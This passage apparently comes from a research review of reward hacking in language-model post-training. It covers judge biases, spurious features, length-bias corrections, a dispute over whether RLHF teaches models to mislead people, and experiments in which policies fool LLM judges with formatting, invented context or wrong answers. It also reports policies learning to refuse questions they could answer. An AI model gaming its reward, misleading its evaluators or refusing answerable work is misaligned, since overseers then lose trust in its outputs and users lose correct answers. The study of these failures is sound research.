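Unlike those two comparisons, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy. It used mathematics problems, with the average score of four evaluator models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average score kept rising. As with reward-model ensembles that favour length, averaging does not remove a flaw that all the judges share.

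The policy itself can supply a less biased grader. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. They treated an answer as correct if at least 20 of the samples agreed on it, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way scored, on average, within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and they refused only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method failed to match the answer key for one combination of policy and dataset, in which the policy often repeated the same wrong answer. Choosing the cut-off therefore still requires some labelled questions.

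### Blocking "I don't know"

A policy that refuses a question could have lost the answer or only stopped giving it. To find out which, Yue and Vance prevented the trained policies from generating "I don't know" or similar phrases. Policies trained against the four strict judges then gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the former states they had refused to answer about. In most cases, they gave the same answer as before training.

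Training therefore changed when the policies answered much more than it changed which questions they could answer. The policies also gained little knowledge from better graders. When the grader was the answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or a judge that saw the reference answer, the knowledge they gained from it corrected only about one in 100 of their answers to new questions. A reward can make an answer the policy already gives more or less likely, but it does not supply the right answer to a question that never came up in training.

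Training sometimes made the models less accurate. In four runs with the answer key, Qwen learned to refuse every question in one dataset. When forced to answer, it was right 4% of the time, down from 26% before training. That answer key had wrongly rejected more than a third of the correct answers, across all kinds of question. Removing the KL penalty also hurt two Llama runs with a lenient judge, in which accuracy fell from 75% to 39%.

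### Extractability

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a study of shortcut learning, found that when several features predict a label, a neural network tends to rely on the one that is easiest to decode from the network before training. It sometimes does this even when a feature that is harder to decode is more predictive.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, defined two quantities to predict this choice. They considered a target feature $t$, which determines the correct label, and a spurious feature $s$, which often accompanies it in the training data. Evidence against the spurious feature is the share of training examples that contain it without the target:

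$$p = \frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}$$

Extractability is how easily the model can learn to detect a feature. The researchers measured it with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. If a classifier quickly learns to predict the labels, few bits are needed and the feature is easy to extract. The ratio $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$ is above 1 when the target feature $t$ is easier to extract than the spurious feature $s$.

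In supervised training, models needed more examples that separated the target from the spurious feature when the target was relatively hard to extract. On sequences of numbers, a model learned an easy target perfectly when only 0.1% of examples did this, but failed to learn a much harder one even when a large share did.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same holds for reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. A separate model scored how positive each continuation was. GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature and for negative text if it did not. For four of the six tasks, the table shows how much evidence GPT-2 needed to earn a high reward on prompts that contained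 only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening hyphen | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The first and last tasks use the same two features with their roles reversed. The policy relied on the hyphen when it was the target, even without evidence against the other feature, but when the hyphen was spurious, half the training prompts had to count against it to keep the policy from relying on it.

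Results were mixed on prompts that had the target feature without the spurious one, a combination that never appeared in training. More evidence clearly helped in the rating task but not in most of the others. In the hardest task, a high share of counterexamples seems to have taught the policy to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the policy did badly on prompts with neither feature. Each task had only one spurious feature.

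Later results are less uniform. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a related method on data with a weak or a strong spurious correlation. Stronger correlations often, but not always, made the models worse. The tool-use experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that evidence against a correlation matters, since the irrelevant instruction had almost no effect once 30% of the prompts containing it were counterexamples.

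Suppressing one shortcut can also make a policy rely more on another. In the safety training that *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes, suppressing the policy's reliance on particular words temporarily increased its reliance on formatting, which a second intervention then reduced.

### How far the two accounts agree

Extractability explains the extremes of Yue and Vance's scale well. A policy can easily recognise a type of question, and errors about whole types spread almost completely. Errors that depended on a hash, which a policy cannot detect, did not spread.

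Refusing all questions about capitals would have been a simpler rule, but Llama stopped answering only those about former states. The grader had accepted most correct answers about present-day capitals, which also helps explain this narrower refusal. When the researchers redistributed the rejections without changing their number, so that the grader also rejected about two thirds of the answers about present-day capitals, Llama refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones.

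The accounts differ on response forms, such as a long answer or a stock phrase. Cruz and colleagues' features are in the prompt, so the policy has to detect them. The policy produces response forms itself, so their spread depends on exposure rather than detection. It can learn to add a phrase to every response without distinguishing between prompts.

Between the extremes, there is less evidence that extractability predicts which errors spread. Yue and Vance tested whether a judge's rejections spread further when they were easier to predict from the question. Within one dataset, the rank correlation was 0.31, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.72, and the judge with the least predictable rejections had the largest effect. They did not measure minimum description length (MDL), so this test is indirect. A better test would measure the MDL of several categories before training, reject the same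 number of correct answers in each, and check whether policies give up the most extractable categories first.

The policy's own uncertainty also affects which prompts it refuses. A simple classifier trained on the judge's verdicts predicted later refusals from the untrained policy's internal activations with an AUROC of 0.93. A classifier trained without those verdicts reached 0.90. Much of what looks like an inherited error may therefore be a tendency to refuse where the policy was already less certain, with the judge's verdicts setting some of the boundaries between refusing and answering.

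Nobody has yet shown that errors about kinds of request spread in the same way when policies write open-ended answers. Yue and Vance tried to set up such a test with 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so they did not train a policy on the task. When writing long answers, a policy whose judge undervalues one kind of request might also hedge, shorten its answers or change their style instead of refusing, and a count of refusals would miss these changes.

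## What each experimental design can show

A confound changes a policy only if the judge learns to favour it, the policy sometimes produces it, and training then makes it more common. An experiment that changes one of these steps and holds the rest fixed can show what that step does but gives little evidence about the others.

### Seven designs

| Design | Example | What a clear result supports | What it leaves open |
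|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in trained policies | Singhal and colleagues found that nearly all the reward gain on WebGPT came with greater length | The feature and the reward rose together in that run | Whether the judge's bias caused the rise |
| Counterfactual pairs scored by a frozen judge | Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites of each answer | The judge favours the feature itself | Whether a policy will learn to produce it |
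| Best-of-n | Shapira and colleagues let reward models choose among growing numbers of answers | Selection by this judge makes the feature more common | What a policy would write after many updates |
| Bias injected into the data | Zhang and colleagues added a few pairs that differed only in format | Such pairs cause a judge bias | Whether messier, natural pairs would do the same |
| Bias injected into the judge | Wang and colleagues added a fixed bonus to the score | The bonus causes the policy to change | Whether judges' natural flaws are as regular as the bonus |
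| Propensity seeded into the policy | Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned doses to 14 patterns | Starting frequency affects which flaw a policy exploits | How policies come to produce flaws unaided |
| Verdicts edited by hand | Yue and Vance changed a grader's verdicts on 12 answers | Those verdicts change behaviour on new prompts | Whether the same happens in other tasks |

Zhang and colleagues traced one bias from added training pairs to a reward model to a policy. Most other arguments about amplification combine results from separate experiments with different judges and policies, so a weak connection between steps can go unnoticed.

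It is particularly easy to read too much into results from counterfactual pairs. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, that used rewrites of equal length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from officials. But the auditors caution that a policy may never learn these features, since a policy that almost never produces triple spaces has little chance of being rewarded for them.

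Best-of-n tests a judge on the policy's own answers with little compute, but it can only select from answers the starting policy generates. If 1% of those answers have a feature and the judge always ranks them above the rest, best-of-64 raises the feature's frequency to $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or about 47%. Reinforcement learning against the same judge could raise it to nearly 100%.

When researchers inject a flaw, they know what it is and can switch it off, which makes cause and effect clear. But they also choose the flaw, so we can't use the share of Wang and colleagues' runs that ended in exploitation to estimate how often policies exploit flaws that judges acquire on their own.

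### Controls

A policy's answers can change during training for reasons unrelated to the judge's flaw. A gold-reward run, which trains the same policy on correct labels, shows how much the answers would change without the flaw. Egashira and colleagues did such a run with a correct checker. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers usually use a stronger judge instead, which may share the bias under study.

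A biased grader may also be stricter or more lenient overall, which can change a policy by itself. Comparing it with an equally strict but unbiased grader separates the two effects. Yue and Vance used random rejections as this control, and these produced about half of Llama's loss on former-state capitals. If they had compared the judge only with the answer key, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the pattern of the judge's errors.

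Runs with identical settings can also end differently, as some of Yue and Vance's did. If a policy exploits a flaw in half of all runs, an experiment with one run will miss it half the time, but an experiment with five runs will miss it only about 3% of the time.

The measured onset can depend heavily on the threshold, as it did for Wang and colleagues' rigid format. Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the training curves can pick one that suits their theory, so it is better to choose it beforehand, as Lyu and colleagues did for the ten runs whose outcomes they predicted.

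Null results show where an explanation fails, but a few of them are weak evidence. None of Lyu and colleagues' three unseeded control runs led to exploitation, but even if 63% of such runs did, three in a row without it would happen about 5% of the time. Their 12 null runs on easy prompts are stronger evidence. If those runs were independent, they would rule out an exploitation rate above about 22% with 95% confidence.

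### From testing a judge to optimising against it

Even a well-controlled test of how a judge scores existing answers cannot show what a policy will do when it trains on those scores. Lamparth and colleagues study this problem in attempts to remove a bias from a judge.

Correcting a reward model's scores for length can remove its bias towards long answers on a benchmark and still fail on the answers of a policy that trains against the corrected scores. The benchmark is an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and answers for testing the reward model. A policy-induced distribution consists of prompts and a particular policy's answers to them.

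To measure a reward model's reliance on a set of features $f_1, \dots, f_K$, Lamparth and colleagues find the weights $w_i$ that make $\sum_i w_i f_i$ the best linear approximation to the reward $r$ on the audit distribution. The standard correction for the first feature, say length, then subtracts its contribution:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - w_1 f_1(x,y)$$

By construction, the corrected reward has zero reliance on length in the audit distribution and the same reliance as before on every other feature. It will therefore always pass a test for length reliance on the same data.

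However, training against the corrected reward can also change other features, because features are correlated in the policy's answers. For example, if the policy's longer answers also contain more hedges, removing the reward for length may make it hedge less.

### Six outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effect by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true reward changed and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed. A feature is spurious if, on the audit distribution, it does not affect expected true reward once the other listed features are fixed.

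| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the audit data used to fit the correction. LLM judges and people may reward different combinations of length and sycophancy, so a length correction may succeed when fitted to one group's labels but fail when fitted to the other's.

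Overcorrection can have two causes, and developers can tell them apart by applying only part of the correction. If subtracting half of $w_1 f_1$ improves true reward, for example, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality, as length does when longer answers include a necessary step.

### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

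The central result is a proof that no score computed on the audit distribution can always tell successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward. The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the audit distribution but have different outcomes after training.

Suppose each answer has three features: length, confidence and accuracy. Accuracy is the true reward. The reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. In the audit data, the features are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

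Now suppose a developer could start training from any of four policies. The reward model, the correction and the audit data are the same each time, so every audit score is the same too. But the features go together differently in each starting policy's answers. For normally distributed features, the covariance approximation from earlier becomes exact, so removing length from the reward changes the average of any feature $f_k$ by

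$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(f_k,\, f_{\text{length}})$$

With β = 1, the four starting policies give these results:

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
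| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves accuracy if a policy's longer answers tend to be less accurate, and lowers it if they tend to be more accurate. The audit data cannot show which will happen because they contain no information about the starting policy.

The word "substitution" is misleading for this construction, because confidence falls in both cases where it changes. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature as substitution, including a reduction. By their definition, a correction that reduces two biases and improves accuracy is a contaminated success, although most developers would prefer it to one that reduces a single bias. The impossibility result doesn't depend on confidence falling. If length were negatively correlated with confidence, confidence would rise and the rest of the argument would still hold.

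The result also depends on the audit data coming from a source other than the starting policy, as is usual for public benchmarks. If developers audit the starting policy's answers and know β, they can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ or $e^{r'/\beta}$ to estimate what training would do. These estimates become unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

Ranking accuracy also cannot detect a change in the scale of the rewards, even when the starting policy stays the same. If a correction halves every difference in reward, the judge still ranks all answers in the same order, but under a fixed KL penalty the policy behaves as if β had doubled. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction.

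Audit scores still have some use. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on data with varying amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the resulting policies' performance under best-of-n, and 0.61 under PPO. Developers can therefore use a benchmark to help choose between reward models, but not to confirm that a particular correction worked.

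Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring true reward and all the listed features under both policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Applying the result requires a good measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features, and developers rarely have either. For example, a test of length, confidence and sycophancy would miss a shift towards more headings.

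### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork reward model from the audit above. They subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds, then tested the policies on MMLU and TriviaQA. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions, and the policy writes its own answer to each one and states its confidence.

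| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But at λ = 8, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than without the penalty, and the policy's stated confidence predicted less well whether its answers were correct. Training without the penalty had neither effect, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

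The evidence that optimisation shifted from length to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedges, because hedges add words and reward models already tend to score them lower. This is plausible, but they did not test whether this reward model favoured stated confidence in the policy's own answers. Shorter answers may also have left out material that helped the policy recall facts, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model had no preference for confidence.

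In the GRPO runs, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after a user questioned it. Data from existing answers, however, suggested that such a penalty might increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. The two measures of sycophancy differ, but these results suggest that a correlation in existing answers may not predict the effect of training.

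The experiment also used only one starting policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, although its authors recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies from different model families.

### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. Score calibration fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Fein and colleagues' method removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. For each prompt, each reward model chose among 64 answers from a small Llama model, with and without each correction.

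On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, score calibration cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts pooled together. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for three reward models the correlation changed from positive to negative. A test on pooled answers alone would therefore have shown an improvement that did not apply to best-of-n selection.

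Score calibration mostly had small effects on quality. In comparisons that adjusted for length, answers chosen with calibrated scores won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time against answers chosen with uncalibrated scores. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model and changed by less than one percentage point for the other four.

Fein and colleagues' method did better. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval. The answers chosen with it won more than half of comparisons for four of the models, but only 46.2% for the fifth, whose correlation was almost zero. So even a good result on a within-prompt test, which matches how selection works, does not guarantee better answers.

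Fein and Lamparth helped develop the method that did better, and the team did not tune score calibration for each reward model. The comparison is therefore more useful as evidence that audit scores can mislead than as a ranking of the two methods.

### A survey of 30 corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to establish that the correction worked.

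In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-64 re-test. Twelve others tested answers after optimisation and reported an improvement, but did not report how a stated list of other spurious features changed. For example, according to the survey, Kim and colleagues' method for length bias raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 19% to 37%, with shorter answers, but some other bias may have grown at the same time. Their test of the reward model used only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so it could not reveal a new bias against long ones.

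The other 13 works do not establish even the effect on true reward. In one, subtracting a measure of sycophancy from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic, but the evaluation did not measure their quality.

Some of the 30 corrections may still have worked. The survey's standard for success is demanding because it requires evidence about features that a correction was never meant to change. But some omissions would be easy to fix. For example, none of the works measured the optimised policy's confidence.

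### A dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

An experiment can optimise a real policy and test it on people, yet still fail to support its main claim. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary RLHF makes a policy better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" describes experiments on question answering and programming. For question answering, the researchers used PPO to train Llama-2-7B on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgements of such arguments or on their general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the researchers rewarded a coding model when its program passed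 the two simplest tests for a problem, to imitate how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each QuALITY answer and ten for each program. They approved the trained policies' answers 6–14 percentage points more often, although correctness barely improved. On QuALITY, they accepted wrong answers 65–70% of the time after training, compared with 41–47% before. They accepted wrong programs 18 points more often. Wen and colleagues concluded that standard training can produce misleading behaviour that no developer intended.

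*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) examined the code for this work and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward models were not given the story, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded.

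A policy in this position gains little from answering correctly. When the reviewers repeated the original training with the general reward model, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The released starting policy already chose B in 88.5% of its answers. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard for people to check.

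The reviewers re-ran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. Their first run, close to the original set-up, reproduced the pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

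The improvement could have come from the newer model or the added reasoning, so the reviewers shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story mattered a great deal for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the same information was missing again.

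This result undercuts the reviewers' own claim that the missing information fully explains the original reward hacking. The newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference, but the reviewers did not test them separately. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. A definition that includes flat accuracy would also count runs in which the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance.

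The ICLR Blogposts team did not repeat the human study, so the original finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for those policies. The team also did not retrain the programming model, or the QuALITY policy with the task-specific reward model. The re-examination mainly weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces this behaviour, because a developer would normally let a policy read the text it is asked about.

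The original researchers defended both choices. They said that popular reinforcement learning software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They still regard the behaviour as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

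The point about limited time is reasonable, since people do approve claims they cannot check. But the people in the study could consult the story, while the reward models could not. The argument also doesn't justify showing the policy only about a tenth of the story, which the original paper did not disclose.

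## How far the results generalise

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". It argues that a judge compresses many human values into one score, so some bad answers score as well as good ones, and strong optimisation pushes the policy towards them. It also describes an escalation in which policies first exaggerate surface features such as length, then fabricate reasoning, and eventually manipulate the judge or the system around it.

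Every judge makes errors, but reinforcement learning does not always exploit them. Two of the eight CHERRL runs ended without exploitation, and so did all 12 of Lyu and colleagues' runs on easy prompts. Longer training might have changed some of these outcomes, but developers also stop training at some point. To predict exploitation from a known bias, or to draw a lesson from one hacked run, we need to know whether the result would hold for another judge, policy or bias, or for a much larger model.

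### Judges without a reference answer

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Eight general-purpose language models served as judges, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Each judge read a problem and a solution but no reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Nobody had injected a bias into the judges or seeded the policies with exploits.

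Wang measured hacking by the fooled fraction:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is its value before training. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers before training and 65% later, $h$ is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5. The depth of hacking is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of new problems before training. The AUROC measures how well the judge's scores separated the untrained policy's right answers from its wrong ones.

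| Judge | AUROC before training | Depth of hacking | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9% |

Across all 12 combinations, AUROC and depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is probably too narrow, because the combinations share judges and policies. Within each of the three families in the table, the larger judge was harder to fool. Size predicted this poorly across families, since depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

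This correlation seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that a judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, but the exploits were different. Lyu's policies learned to submit lone symbols or empty claims, which hardly ever appear among ordinary answers, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it will catch them. Wang's policies exploited the kinds of mistakes they already made, and AUROC measures how well a judge catches those.

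An AI agent classified 220 accepted answers that an automatic check had marked wrong. Of these, 127 followed a wrong plan, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. One solution was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected. These policies therefore did not begin with surface features, contrary to what the survey's order of escalation would suggest, and an audit for length or formatting would have missed the problem.

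The policies cannot have relied much on memorised answers either. At eight problems per step, even the longest runs covered only 2,000 of the 5,473 training problems, so a policy had little chance to see one twice. The fooled fraction may have risen partly because the mix of wrong answers changed. As training made the policies more consistent, they presumably produced fewer garbled solutions that any judge would reject. The judge would then accept a larger share of the remaining wrong answers even if the policy had learned nothing about the judge.

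To measure the effect of the judges' errors, Wang repeated the training with correct labels as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 percentage points on new problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), whereas no combination of policy and judge gained more than 4 points on average. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points with correct labels, which could be chance, so we can't attribute its failure to improve to the judges' errors. The errors do explain its losses, because with correct labels it still solved 32% of problems after 150 steps, compared with 2% to 11% under the three judges with the lowest AUROC.

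A developer could easily have missed this failure during training. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the answers sampled for training became more accurate for a while. Wang examined four of these combinations at step 50 and found that the policies had mostly become more likely to give answers they already favoured. In one, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points. When the policy always chose the most probable next token, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

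Wang also tested whether hacking takes longer when the judge has a larger lead in ability over the policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter one had over the larger policy, yet the small policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times as fast. This counts against the idea, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the lead from that of AUROC. The test also included no judge that was clearly weaker than its policy. The smallest judge solved 58.5% of the problems, and the policy it graded solved 61%.

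Wang ended the experiment with a blind test of prediction. Using the first eight combinations, Wang screened eight new measures of a judge and chose one whose rank correlation with depth was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUROC. Wang fixed the predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges. The chosen measure put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order. AUROC put all three in the right order, but a random ordering would be right one time in six, so the test is inconclusive. Exposure also lost some of its lead on judges outside the core set. A measure that performs best on a handful of judges may do so partly by chance.

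The evidence supports using AUROC on a policy's own answers as a rough way to choose among judges of this kind, but not to predict how much a policy will fool a new judge. It also does not support using AUROC to choose among fine-tuned judges, since Huang and colleagues' judge became both more accurate and easier to hack after fine-tuning.

### Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), some judges reasoned before scoring answers to open-ended requests. The gold judge was a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then used the Qwen3 judges' own scores as rewards to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

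Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, and most of those had also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Did the gold judge's scores reveal hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, 14B | 87.8 | Yes |
| Direct scoring with the gold judge's rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Yes |
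| Reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only, 4B | 85.1 | Yes |
| Reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only, 8B | 86.0 | Yes |
| Reasoning, imitating the gold judge first, 4B | 85.9 | No |
| Reasoning, imitating the gold judge first, 8B | 89.3 | No |

Agreement did not predict whether a judge would lead to hacking. The judge with the highest agreement did, while a 4-billion-parameter judge with lower agreement produced policies that the gold judge scored highly until the end of training. Among judges that scored directly, larger ones delayed hacking and allowed a higher peak, but every policy trained against them eventually hacked, and a KL penalty did not prevent this.

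The apparent success of the last two judges is misleading because the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge rather than answer well. One policy's outputs also deceived GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

"No" in the table means only that the gold judge did not detect hacking. Judges that had learned to reason like the gold judge may also have picked up its weaknesses, so a policy that fooled one could fool the other. Any experiment that uses a strong judge to measure true quality has this problem, because an exploit that fools the strong judge looks like real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues relied less on any one evaluator by using three frontier judges from different model families, though these may still share errors.

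Some exploits are specific to one judge. Wang used Llama-3.2-3B, without further training, to score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers from the runs with the smallest Qwen judge gave fooled fractions of only 0.05 and −0.18, meaning they fooled Llama little more than ordinary wrong answers did, or less. For the two larger Qwen judges, the fractions ranged from 0.07 to 0.36. Perhaps stronger judges catch the errors that other judges would also catch, which leaves the policy with errors that several judges miss.

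Together, the results show that reasoning can greatly change how long hacking takes and what it looks like, but not that a reasoning judge is safe to optimise against.

### The same judge with different policies

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a case by accident while training four models on four mixtures of reward, for 16 runs in total. One mixture used only mathematics. The other three, covering 12 runs, included answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, which GPT-4o graded against reference answers. In one of these runs, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, judged accuracy began to climb steeply after about 400 steps. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, it rose from about 5% to about 95%. The other runs stayed normal.

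The policy had not learned the answers. At the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its answers to a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su does not explain why the 31.3% acceptance rate is so far below the 95% on the training curve, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Grading the same answers five times gave acceptance rates between 32% and 34%, so noise in the judge did not cause the inflated scores.

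The policy's answers were longer than the other policies' and full of headings and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. To test whether layout alone could raise the score, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat existing answers without changing their content. Judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3% for the untrained model, and by 11 or 12 points for two policies that had not hacked. GPT-4o may have corrected some answers while reformatting them, so the effect of layout could be smaller. Layout is unlikely to be the whole exploit, because reformatting left the untrained model's answers well short of 31.3%. More than half of the hacked policy's HotpotQA answers also contained a section of invented context.

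If the judge did favour structured answers, all 12 policies could have earned more by adding structure, yet only one did. Each combination of model and training mixture had a single run, so we cannot tell whether the model, the mixture or chance caused this difference.

The remedy's effect is uncertain for the same reason. Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and saw no hacking in many later runs, but the original prompt had led to hacking in only one run of 12. If that were the true rate, ten runs in a row would show no hacking about 42% of the time even with the original prompt. A better test would be to repeat the one configuration that led to hacking several times with each prompt.

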